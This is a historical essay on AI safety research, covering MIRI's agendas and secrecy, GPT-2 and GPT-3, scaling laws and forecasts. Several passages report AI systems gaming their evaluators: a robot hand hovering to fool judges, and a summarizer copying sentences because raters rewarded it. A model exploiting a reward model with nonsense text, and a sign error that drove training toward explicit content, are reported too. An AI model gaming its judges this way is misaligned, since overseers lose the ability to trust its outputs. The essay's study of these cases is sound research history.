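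The people who replied to Ngo disagreed about whether the theory was relevant to current AI. One of them had contributed the main idea behind the 2014 result on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. This commenter described agent foundations as an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, but now saw little connection between it and aligning the systems companies were building. Taylor pointed out that a real theory of intelligence might speed up AI development as well as alignment. Ngo thought it would help alignment more, but acknowledged that he had yet to make the case.

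Another commenter suspected that intelligence is too complicated for theories like those in physics, so any simple theory would need absurd assumptions. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, although he granted that some fields have never found such laws. Someone else pointed out that steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics, and argued that scientists needed working engines to measure before they could develop the theory. A further reply corrected this history by noting that James Watt's improved engine of the 1760s depended on the separate condenser, which his friend Joseph Black's research on heat had helped make possible.

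## MIRI's unpublished research programme, 2017 to 2020

To adapt to the rise of machine learning, MIRI drew up a list of safety problems for learning systems in 2016, but it had largely set that work aside by the end of 2017. It then put most of its effort into finding a foundation for AI that people could understand and align more easily than deep learning. MIRI kept this research private, and in December 2020 it announced that the project had largely failed.

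### The 2016 machine-learning agenda

In July 2016, a month after *Concrete Problems* appeared, MIRI said it would spend about half its research time on a new agenda. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains that the agenda was meant for a future in which advanced AI arrived fairly soon and grew directly out of existing machine learning, neither of which agent foundations assumed. In an online discussion that year, MIRI called this scenario relatively pessimistic, because it left little time for alignment research and the AI would be hardly more principled than deep learning.

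Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out eight problems:

- *Inductive ambiguity identification*: noticing when the training examples do not settle how to classify a new case
- *Robust human imitation*: imitating a person who is doing a difficult task
- *Informed oversight*: acting in ways that a supervisor can accurately judge
- *Generalisable environmental goals*: pursuing a goal in the world instead of a sensor reading that suggests success
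- *Conservative concepts*: learning categories that leave out strange borderline cases
- *Impact measures*: achieving a goal with few side effects
- *Mild optimisation*: stopping once the result is good enough
- *Averting instrumental incentives*: having no reason to deceive the operators or compete for resources

Taylor and colleagues illustrated ambiguity with an old story about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the story, all the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so the network learned to measure brightness. A safer system would detect that its training photographs showed no Soviet tanks under cloud and ask for guidance.

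One existing method, "knows what it knows" learning, does this by keeping every hypothesis that fits the examples so far and answering only when they all agree. Suppose someone shows it an American tank in sunshine. The hypothesis about tank type gives "American" and the hypothesis about brightness gives "Soviet", so the system asks a person, and the reply eliminates brightness. In simple cases like this one, each question removes at least one hypothesis. A system that starts with 100 hypotheses, one of them correct, therefore needs at most 99 questions and makes no mistakes. This guarantee fails if none of the hypotheses is correct. Researchers had efficient versions only for simple sets of hypotheses, not for anything as flexible as a neural network.

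Informed oversight is difficult because a supervisor can be more intelligent than a system and still misjudge its work. A program trained to write novels might reword an existing book, and a person would have to find the original to see the copying. Christiano had suggested training such a system to attach a report to each novel listing the works it drew on, and rewarding it for an informative report even if the report lowered the novel's score. This might catch plagiarism, but nobody knew what a report should contain to reveal kinds of cheating that the designers had not imagined. A year later, OpenAI's robot hand fooled its human judges by hovering in front of an object, a simple case of the same problem.

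Two of the agenda's four authors, Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, had left MIRI by the time of its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). *2017 in Review* (2018) describes the eight problems as highly important but "less obviously tractable" than MIRI's other research. The problems had become more important to MIRI when it revised its timelines in spring 2017, just as it was losing the people who worked on them. Meanwhile, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were testing ideas about closely related problems on real learning systems.

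### An alternative to gradient descent

Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts all the parameters by small amounts in the direction that reduces the error. This works even if nobody understands what the network has learned. In its new programme, MIRI looked for another way to build capable systems, designed from the start so that people could understand and align them.

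MIRI began to explore the ideas behind this programme in earnest in 2017 and described its aims, without technical details, in November 2018. In the *2018 Update* (2018), Soares credits the ideas to himself, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had written the agent foundations agenda with him. The most ambitious aim was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would apply as broadly as gradient descent. MIRI also wanted to identify parts of thinking that a person could follow, without returning to the hand-written rules of older AI, and to run experiments on alignment problems harder than any yet expressed in code. It did not expect its algorithms to match deep learning in speed or convenience, and Soares wrote that they would not be classifying images any time soon.

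Soares explained the worry about gradient descent by comparing it with evolution. Evolution selected human ancestors for spreading their genes, but it produced people who want other things and use birth control. Training might likewise produce an AGI that performs well on its developers' task but has different internal goals. He thought that making existing systems more robust would not solve this, because an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align. Christiano, by contrast, was betting that people could align systems built with known methods.

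MIRI's plan depended on both finding an alternative technical approach and having developers adopt it. In its December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) described the most likely route to a good outcome as a careful, security-conscious AGI project with a large enough lead to spend time on safety. The project's developers would need to know what problem each part of their system was solving. MIRI hoped its research would help such a project choose an approach that made this possible. MIRI believed no existing project met all its conditions.

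The programme could use software engineers, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual type of mathematician. MIRI's first two engineering hires were Jesse Liptrap, who had worked at Google, and Nick Tarleton, the former lead architect of a search startup. MIRI planned to add about ten research staff over two years, mostly engineers, and expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that checks whether the parts of a program fit together before running it. They could therefore learn quickly whether their code was consistent, although consistent code could still rest on a mistaken idea about alignment.

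MIRI had the money to hire faster than it did. It raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its total for 2016, and about 42% of that came in cryptocurrency while prices were booming. According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), spending in 2018 was just over $3.75 million, already more than the forecast for 2019. Some of the extra money paid for internships and a new office. MIRI added only three researchers that year, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and by May 2019 it thought it was more likely to make six to eight hires by the end of the year than ten.

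### Deconfusion

Soares called the purpose of both the old and the new research *deconfusion*, which he defined as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he could not understand how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By twenty, he could think about it clearly because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had developed.

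Soares believed that alignment was at a similarly early stage. AlphaGo seemed unlikely to take over the world even with vastly more computing power and, intuitively, one reason was that it reasoned only about a Go board. Some dangers arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say exactly what that meant. A hunter-gatherer with mistaken beliefs about forest spirits is still reasoning about the real world in a way that a chess program is not. He thought researchers could not even name the alignment problem properly until they could state such distinctions precisely.

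The example of infinity shows that better concepts can matter a great deal, but not how to recognise progress before they are complete. Soares acknowledged this difficulty, writing that for the time being people would have to judge MIRI's results mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. An ImageNet team could point to its error rate, and Christiano's group could show a robot doing a backflip. MIRI had no comparable test, so it depended more on the judgement of people who could read its work.

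### Why MIRI stopped publishing

In April 2017, MIRI said it would keep its exploratory work private at least until late that year. In its 2018 update, it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning results would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them.

MIRI kept its research private partly because alignment research might help people build AGI. Soares argued that if MIRI's discoveries were like interval arithmetic, it should spread them as widely as possible. Interval arithmetic gives an upper and lower limit for every answer, so users know how large the rounding errors could be. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but not faster. The discoveries might instead be like probability theory, which cannot by itself identify a cat in a photograph but was central to the development of machine learning. Nobody could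 tell in advance which of the two they would resemble.

The policy followed from MIRI's older hope that safety knowledge would develop ahead of knowledge that increases risk. Suppose safety research needs 15 more years and AGI is 16 years away. If publishing an insight saves safety researchers one year and AGI developers two, both finish in 14 years. Publishing then increases the risk, even though it speeds up safety research, because it removes the one-year margin.

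Soares recognised that this danger was smaller if deep learning was already close to AGI, because developers would get there before they could use MIRI's ideas. But his colleagues disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. This argument for secrecy therefore depended mainly on the possibility of long timelines, even though MIRI's sense of urgency came mainly from the possibility of short ones. That was a reasonable way to hedge, but if AGI was in fact close, MIRI gave up outside help for very little protection.

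The other main reason for secrecy was to help the researchers think. Soares wrote that he and others had been holding back from ideas whose effect on AI capabilities they had not yet considered, and that this excluded many of the most promising directions. At closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, researchers reported thinking more freely, because they could have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share. Soares also thought that early results were too muddled to be worth explaining. He compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks on electricity and magnetism. Most scientists could ignore the notebooks until James Clerk Maxwell had condensed them into a few equations, although Maxwell was able to do this because he could read Faraday's work.

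MIRI expected that under the policy it would find recruiting harder, get less advice from scientists elsewhere and contribute less to other people's research, and that donors would find it harder to know whether its work deserved support. A writer who compared AI safety charities for donors every year argued that donors could not tell whether an organisation published nothing because its results were dangerous, because it had no results, or because its staff enjoyed feeling that they had important secrets. Giving money on trust would reward charlatans, while refusing would put pressure on honest researchers to reveal dangerous ideas. The writer suggested that large donors could inspect the research and vouch for it, but knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

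A supporter replied that few outsiders had checked MIRI's work when it was public. Christiano and Wei Dai had engaged with it, but mostly to say that they did not see why it would succeed. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had also found it difficult to judge the technical quality of MIRI's research. Openness had therefore brought MIRI less scrutiny than one might expect. Still, an outside researcher's praise for logical induction had helped MIRI win a much larger grant in 2017, and the researcher could not have assessed the result if it had been secret.

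MIRI's yearly predictions of its own public progress soon became less useful too. In the 2018 review, published work met the prediction in two categories and fell short in three, but MIRI warned that the scores no longer indicated its overall progress, because more of the research had stayed private than it had expected. It made no predictions for 2019. Outsiders had only general statements about the new programme. In the 2018 review, MIRI described its progress as "steady and significant" but significantly slower than it would have liked. In December 2019 it again reported steady progress but said it was disappointed with the concrete results.

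### The December 2020 announcement

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares said that the project had "largely failed, in the sense that neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope" to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the fault lay in their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He and many colleagues still had some hope for the theory.

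MIRI gave up the work partly because Soares thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. He believed it should give way to something with a real chance of influencing the first AGI systems. Two years earlier, he had considered it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion in time.

The announcement gives little basis for judging the idea's technical merits. Soares could not tell whether the theory was wrong, in which case other researchers should avoid it, or whether MIRI had merely implemented it badly, in which case someone else might try again. Outsiders had even less evidence because the work was private. Secrecy may itself have contributed to the failure. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and that his impression, contrary to some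 views at MIRI, was that this slows it down significantly. He also recalled a general assumption that something would happen if MIRI came up with a good enough idea, though he was unsure what. He was writing about MIRI's secret work in general, so his account supports this explanation for the programme's failure but does not establish it.

Some staff who had worked on the programme left, some tried to rescue it and others moved to new experiments. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, partly because it had moved staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic, and expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. It held no fundraiser that winter because it wanted to have a firmer plan to offer donors first. Its research leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals and expected their next direction to be unlike those popular elsewhere.

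A MIRI staff member explained that the institute was scaling back only its newer research, after some readers thought it was abandoning agent foundations. Work on the older problems had continued in public. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published a framework called Cartesian frames, which treats the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as depending on how one divides up the situation, rather than as fixed. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the truth, which is the situation in which the guarantee for the tank classifier fails. Another MIRI researcher, Evan Hubinger, compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, covering the leading ideas in prosaic alignment. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) listed his comparison as a new paper directly below the news that the private programme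 had made less progress than expected.

### From alignment research to an international halt

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans and supporting some research on a smaller scale, but it did not find a new approach that it wanted to commit to. In a discussion of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee giving a personal opinion called the research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" but said it had produced essentially nothing.

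In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people until humanity understood the technology far better. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. MIRI would continue alignment research but doubted that it could succeed in time without a halt.

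This reversed the research-first strategy of the early 2010s. Bourgon said MIRI changed course because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution soon enough, and because the public and policymakers had responded to warnings about extinction better than it expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, for example, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Bourgon considered success through policy very unlikely, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

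One colleague dissented in the same statement, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research than to public campaigning. The colleague thought technical evidence aimed at government advisers and AI companies would do more good over the next few years than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. MIRI (2024) drew a different objection when it announced in June that it was parting with its agent foundations team. A reader argued that a halt is useful only if people use the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not want to support research on the problems it thought somebody would eventually have to solve.

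In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argued for a halt. MIRI also has a technical governance team, which works on how governments could control AI development. In 2026 MIRI still opposes building superintelligence, and its website displays the message "Do Not Accept the creation of superintelligence" even above the review of its 2018 research.

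## GPT-2, scaling laws and GPT-3

While MIRI looked for a replacement for gradient descent, OpenAI used gradient descent to train larger and larger networks to predict text. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size, in May 2020. Between the two announcements, OpenAI researchers published a simple formula that related a model's size to the accuracy of its predictions. Forecasters now had a measure of progress regular enough to extrapolate, and safety researchers had systems that worked in ordinary language.

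### Learning from the next word

A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to everything that might come next. It works in *tokens*, each of which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of the whole passage:

P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". During training, the model predicts each token in turn, and gradient descent adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. In 2016 Karnofsky had singled out learning from unlabelled data as a problem that might slow the whole field.

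Predicting text can teach a model other tasks. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues pointed out that web pages are full of accidental demonstrations of these tasks. For example, someone quotes a French sentence and then translates it into English. A model that has learned some French will predict the translation better, so learning to translate improves its predictions. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn many tasks this way.

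They tested the idea with GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. Google researchers had introduced this type of network in 2017. It can draw on any earlier token in a passage when it predicts the next one. GPT-2's training text came from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. On a test of answering questions about a document, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four comparison systems without training on the more than 127,000 worked examples used to train them. It scored 70.7% on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that had come up on Yudkowsky's conference panel. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%.

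GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent prose, but it was unreliable. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI at first withheld the full model because it feared people would use it for spam and fake news, then released larger versions in stages.

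### The scaling law

Researchers measure how well a language model predicts text by its *loss*. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 1.39 if that probability was 25%, and zero if it was 100%. The overall loss is the average over a large amount of text.

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how the loss changes with a model's size. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the ones that encode the vocabulary, and found that the results followed a curve:

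L(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^α

Here *N* is the number of parameters, α is about 0.076 and *N*c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. The formula applies when the model has enough data and trains for long enough. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it gives a loss of about 2.30, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For a model ten times as large, it gives 1.93, equivalent to about seven tokens. Since 10 to the power −0.076 is 0.84, every tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by about 16%.

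Similar curves described the effect of adding data or computing power. The network's shape had little effect by comparison, and a model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss fell steadily but slowly as models grew. Halving it by adding parameters alone would take a model about 9,000 times as large.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend levelling off, but they knew it had to eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly. Their formulas for data and computing power would start to contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so they expected the trend to break down by that point.

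Language models' loss fell far more regularly than ImageNet error rates had, and OpenAI soon used GPT-3 to test whether the trend would continue.

### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and much the same design as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that the loss departed only slightly from the established trend over another hundredfold increase in computing power.

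*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, focused mainly on whether a larger model would be better at picking up a task from a few examples. In few-shot testing, a person puts some solved examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. Its parameters don't change, so whatever it picks up from the examples lasts only as long as the prompt. Most systems at the time needed thousands of examples and a separate round of training for each task.

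| Test | Best earlier system | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 68.0% | 86.4% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 68.0%, with documents to consult | 71.2%, from memory |
| Choosing the ending of a short story (StoryCloze) | 91.8% | 87.7% |
| Choosing what happens next (HellaSwag) | 85.6% | 79.3% |
| Questions people had typed into Google (Natural Questions) | 44.5%, with documents to consult | 29.9%, from memory |

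GPT-3 lost more of these comparisons than it won, but most of the competing models had been trained specifically for the test. It also did things nobody had trained it to do. It got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so it had not memorised the answers. Its mistakes often came from failing to carry a one. It could recover a word with stray punctuation between the letters about two-thirds of the time. It also scored 65.2% on analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, while applicants had averaged 57% on those questions.

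In another experiment, about 80 people read short news articles and judged whether a person or GPT-2 had written each one. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. For articles from a deliberately bad model, they were right 86% of the time.

GPT-3 also scored close to 90% on Winograd schemas. Three years earlier, the panellist had been sure that no system would reach 80% or 90% within two years. Many of the schemas appeared in GPT-3's training text in a different format, but its score was only slightly lower on the rest.

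*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described learning from a few examples as surprising behaviour that GPT-2 had mostly lacked. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reported that researchers at a workshop on language models found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more text.

### What the loss leaves out

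The scaling law predicted GPT-3's loss but not its ability to do arithmetic. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions of the model. The largest of these, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit sums about half the time and every other kind of arithmetic problem less than a tenth of the time. Under the scaling law, going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters should cut the loss by about 18%, but researchers could not have predicted from that figure that the full model would usually get three-digit addition right.

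A model can gain an ability while its loss curve hardly moves, partly because the loss is an average. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on doing a sum, and that the probability a model gives the right answer on those tokens rises from 1% to 99%. Its loss on those tokens falls by about 4.6, but its average loss over all tokens falls by less than 0.0005. Kaplan and colleagues had warned of this, comparing it to economic growth, which looks smooth in total and doesn't show which inventions produced it.

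A lower loss does not improve performance on every task. No version of GPT-3 could reverse the letters of a word, and even the largest did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another. Forecasters could roughly predict the loss of a model of a given size, but nobody knew what loss would correspond to general AI.

### The 2022 correction on data

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised using extra computing power mostly to make models larger. For ten times the computing power, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice and trained most of the largest models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens, the same as GPT-3, regardless of model size.

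For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computing power, a model should be about 3.2 times as large and trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens. They attributed the earlier advice partly to Kaplan's group using one training schedule for every run. Training works best when the adjustments to the model shrink on a schedule that matches the length of the run, so the fixed schedule made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Most of the Kaplan group's models were also much smaller than theirs.

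To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as the company's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests, and its smaller size made it considerably cheaper to run. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for each parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two.

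They fitted a new formula:

L(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*D* is the number of training tokens, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The replication attempt *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) disputed the narrow error margins on some of these constants, but its results still supported the advice to increase model size and data together.

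The correction had mixed implications for timelines. Developers had been wasting computing power and could make faster progress on the same budget, but they would need far more text than they had planned for.

### Two readings of GPT-3

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer well known in the AI risk community, argued in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 was evidence for a simple route to general AI. A network that learns to predict text first picks up easy regularities, such as spelling and grammar. After that, it can lower its loss only by learning harder ones, such as facts about the world, what a character in a story wants, or whether an argument follows. The last small reductions in loss therefore require something close to reasoning. GPT-3 had cost only a few million dollars in computing, and its loss was still falling as predicted. Branwen thought that much larger models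 would gain further abilities without anyone designing them, and he criticised researchers who had dismissed this possibility and did not reconsider after GPT-3.

His argument gives a good reason to expect training to push a model towards reasoning. It doesn't show that a model of affordable size will learn to reason, and under the scaling law each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before.

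A LessWrong writer who posts as nostalgebraist called the GPT-3 paper disappointing, arguing that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2 and that the examples in a prompt might only help it recognise a task it already knew. Brown and colleagues could not rule this out. They thought GPT-3 probably learned to unscramble words from the prompt but must have learned to translate during training. In *MIT Technology Review*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reported giving GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the drinker was dead. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 was fluent but had no dependable grasp of the world.

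Branwen replied to tests of this kind that prompting can show that a model knows something but not that it doesn't, since a different prompt might succeed. He was right about the logic, and GPT-3 users did get much better results with practice. But this defence makes his position harder to refute, because it lets anyone blame a failure on the wording. A model that answers correctly only when asked in the right way is still unreliable in practice.

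OpenAI's own researchers took a position between the two camps. Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up prediction alone would probably reach a limit. They noted that the training objective treats every token as equally important, that a useful assistant has to pursue goals rather than only predict text, and that GPT-3 had no experience of the physical world. They suggested adding images, using reinforcement learning, or learning the objective from people.

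### Irpan's forecasts of 2015 and 2020

Before these developments, Alex Irpan, a Google researcher who worked on robot learning, had written down when he expected AGI, so his case shows how much these years changed one informed person's mind. *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people in at least 95% of economically valuable work.

| Probability that AGI exists | 2015 forecast | 2020 forecast |
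|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 |

His forecast changed much more for the near future than for the median date. Between 2015 and 2020, his 10% date moved from 2045 to 2035, which cut the time remaining from 30 years to 15. His median moved only five years earlier, but because five years had also passed, it was ten years closer.

He changed his forecast partly to correct his own overconfidence. His earlier forecast had put only five years between the 10% and 50% marks, which he now called absurdly skewed. Research had surprised him in both directions often enough that he thought he should spread his probabilities more widely.

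He also thought he had overlooked better tools. He had put off reading Yudkowsky's "fire alarm" essay for years because friends had summarised it as a set of historical anecdotes. When he read it, its argument that researchers judge the future by how hard their work is with present tools persuaded him. He pointed out that small improvements multiply. Ten gains of 26% make a process ten times better, and may be easier to find than a single tenfold improvement.

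Another reason was that by 2020 networks were learning well from unlabelled images and text, sooner than Irpan had expected. In 2015 he had expected the need for human labelling to hold the field back. A model ten times as large needed between 4 and 50 times as much data, depending on the published estimate, and no one could label that much.

Finally, he had once guessed that progress towards AGI would come half from computing power and half from better algorithms, but he now estimated 65 percent from computing power and 35 percent from algorithms. This shortened his timeline because worldwide consumer demand drives hardware improvements, whereas new ideas depend on a fairly small research community. He suspected that many humanlike ways of learning might simply appear in larger models.

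GPT-3 prompted Irpan to write the post, but he had changed his dates before people began experimenting with it. He said the particular years came from a gut feeling, and his reasons explain the direction of the change much better than its size. He disliked forecasts that estimate the brain's computing power and then predict AGI for the year when computers catch up, which he considered an oversimplification. Within weeks of his post, Open Philanthropy shared a far more elaborate forecast of that general kind.

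### The biological anchors report

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft called *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*. She wanted to see whether an explicit calculation would support Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. In an interview with Filan, she defined transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every 2.5 years instead of every 25.

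Earlier forecasters had asked when a computer as powerful as a brain would become cheap. Cotra thought their dates were too early because they left out the cost of finding a program to run on such a computer. Deep learning finds programs by training, so she asked instead when someone could afford to train a single model that would transform the economy if people used copies of it everywhere.

To estimate how much computation a transformative model would need, Cotra started with her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. His estimate assumes that each synapse, or connection between neurons, fires about once a second and does one or a few operations each time. She then compared human designs with natural ones. Cameras are still worse than eyes in several ways, and solar panels cost far more to make than leaves, so she supposed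 that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need to be about ten times as large as the brain estimate implies.

Training such a model takes far more computation than running it. Cotra used trends from existing networks to make three estimates of the training computation, which came to very roughly 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. They differ mainly in how long the model must act before it gets feedback on its performance. She based three other estimates more directly on biology. The lowest started from the computation a brain does while a person grows up, and the highest from the computation done by all animals' nervous systems over evolution. The third used the size of the human genome as a guide to the size of the model. Altogether, her estimates covered about 22 orders of magnitude.

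**Price of computation.** Chips improve, so a dollar buys more operations each year.

**Algorithmic progress.** Better methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach the same result.

Cotra assumed that the largest training budget would reach about $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it equaled 1% of a large country's economy.

Suppose, in round numbers, that training would take 10³³ operations with 2020 methods and that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. Suppose also that the price of an operation halves every two and a half years, and that the number of operations required halves every three years as algorithms improve.

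| Year | Operations needed | Operations per dollar | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10³³ | 10¹⁷ | $10 quadrillion |
| 2035 | 3.1 × 10³¹ | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $4.9 trillion |
| 2050 | 9.8 × 10²⁹ | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | $2.4 billion |

A developer willing to spend $100 billion could afford the model in about 2043. Costs fall so quickly that a requirement ten times as large would delay that date by only about four and a half years. A forecaster can therefore misjudge the requirement by a factor of a thousand and still be within 14 years of the right date. But a range of 22 orders of magnitude, at four and a half years each, spans about a century.

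Cotra weighted the anchors by judgement and combined them, which gave a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median near 2050. This supported Karnofsky's earlier figure and, unlike his, came with steps that readers could examine and change. The forecast was still rough, and she told Filan that people should have been very uncertain before her report and should remain so after it. She had hoped to fill in the middle ground between people who expected AGI any day and people who thought that deep learning could never produce it and that it was some 70 years away.

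### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

In December 2021 Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that an AGI will not use computation the way a brain or evolution does, so the amount they used is almost no help in estimating how much an AGI will need. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar calculation in 1988 and arrived at about 2010. Yudkowsky also objected to treating algorithmic progress as a steady halving of the computation required. He argued that a new idea can make a task possible that no realistic amount of computing could have achieved with the old methods, and that nobody can extrapolate from a trend to predict when such an idea will come.

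Yudkowsky was also suspicious of Cotra's median, which was 30 years ahead, because forecasters had been placing AGI about that far away for decades. Muehlhauser had noticed much the same pattern in past predictions. Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than 2050, but he declined to replace her distribution with his own.

Karnofsky answered later that month that he valued the report mainly for the limits it set on AI timelines. If existing methods would produce transformative AI given enough computing power, it should arrive roughly by the time someone can afford that much. A new idea of the kind Yudkowsky described would only make it arrive sooner. Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to treat the risk as urgent, and on this reading Yudkowsky's criticism does not weaken the case for doing so.

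The reply defends the report's practical conclusion but gives up its median, which many readers had taken as its main finding. The limit is also uncertain. Cotra had acknowledged that developers might be able to afford the computation but still lack suitable data or training environments, which would make the true date later. The limit also assumes that scaling up known methods would eventually be enough, and GPT-3 was the best evidence for that. Cotra and Irpan have both since moved their dates earlier.

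### Training language models on human preferences

OpenAI's 2018 debate experiment used pixels because language models were not good enough for a debate in words. GPT-2 made new experiments possible for safety researchers. In 2019, Christiano, Amodei, Irving and five colleagues at OpenAI trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 using a reward model that learns from people's choices. The same method had earlier taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

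Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave people the start of a passage and four possible continuations, and asked them to pick the best. With about 5,000 such choices, the model learned to write vivid descriptions that people preferred to the original GPT-2's 86% of the time. To stop it from exploiting mistakes in the reward model, they subtracted a penalty:

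reward = *r* − β log(π / ρ)

Here *r* is the reward model's score, π is the probability the trained model gives the text, ρ is the probability the original model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the score of text that the original model would almost never have written. Without it, the model scored well by producing nonsensical strings of cheerful words.

Summarizing was harder. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences, doing so 98% of the time for news articles. The human judges preferred these summaries even to ones written by people. The researchers had told the judges to mark down inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. As with OpenAI's robot hand, the model had learned to do what its judges rewarded instead of what the researchers wanted.

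A more alarming accident came from a programming error that reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. Because the instructions told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote only such text, whatever opening it was given. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

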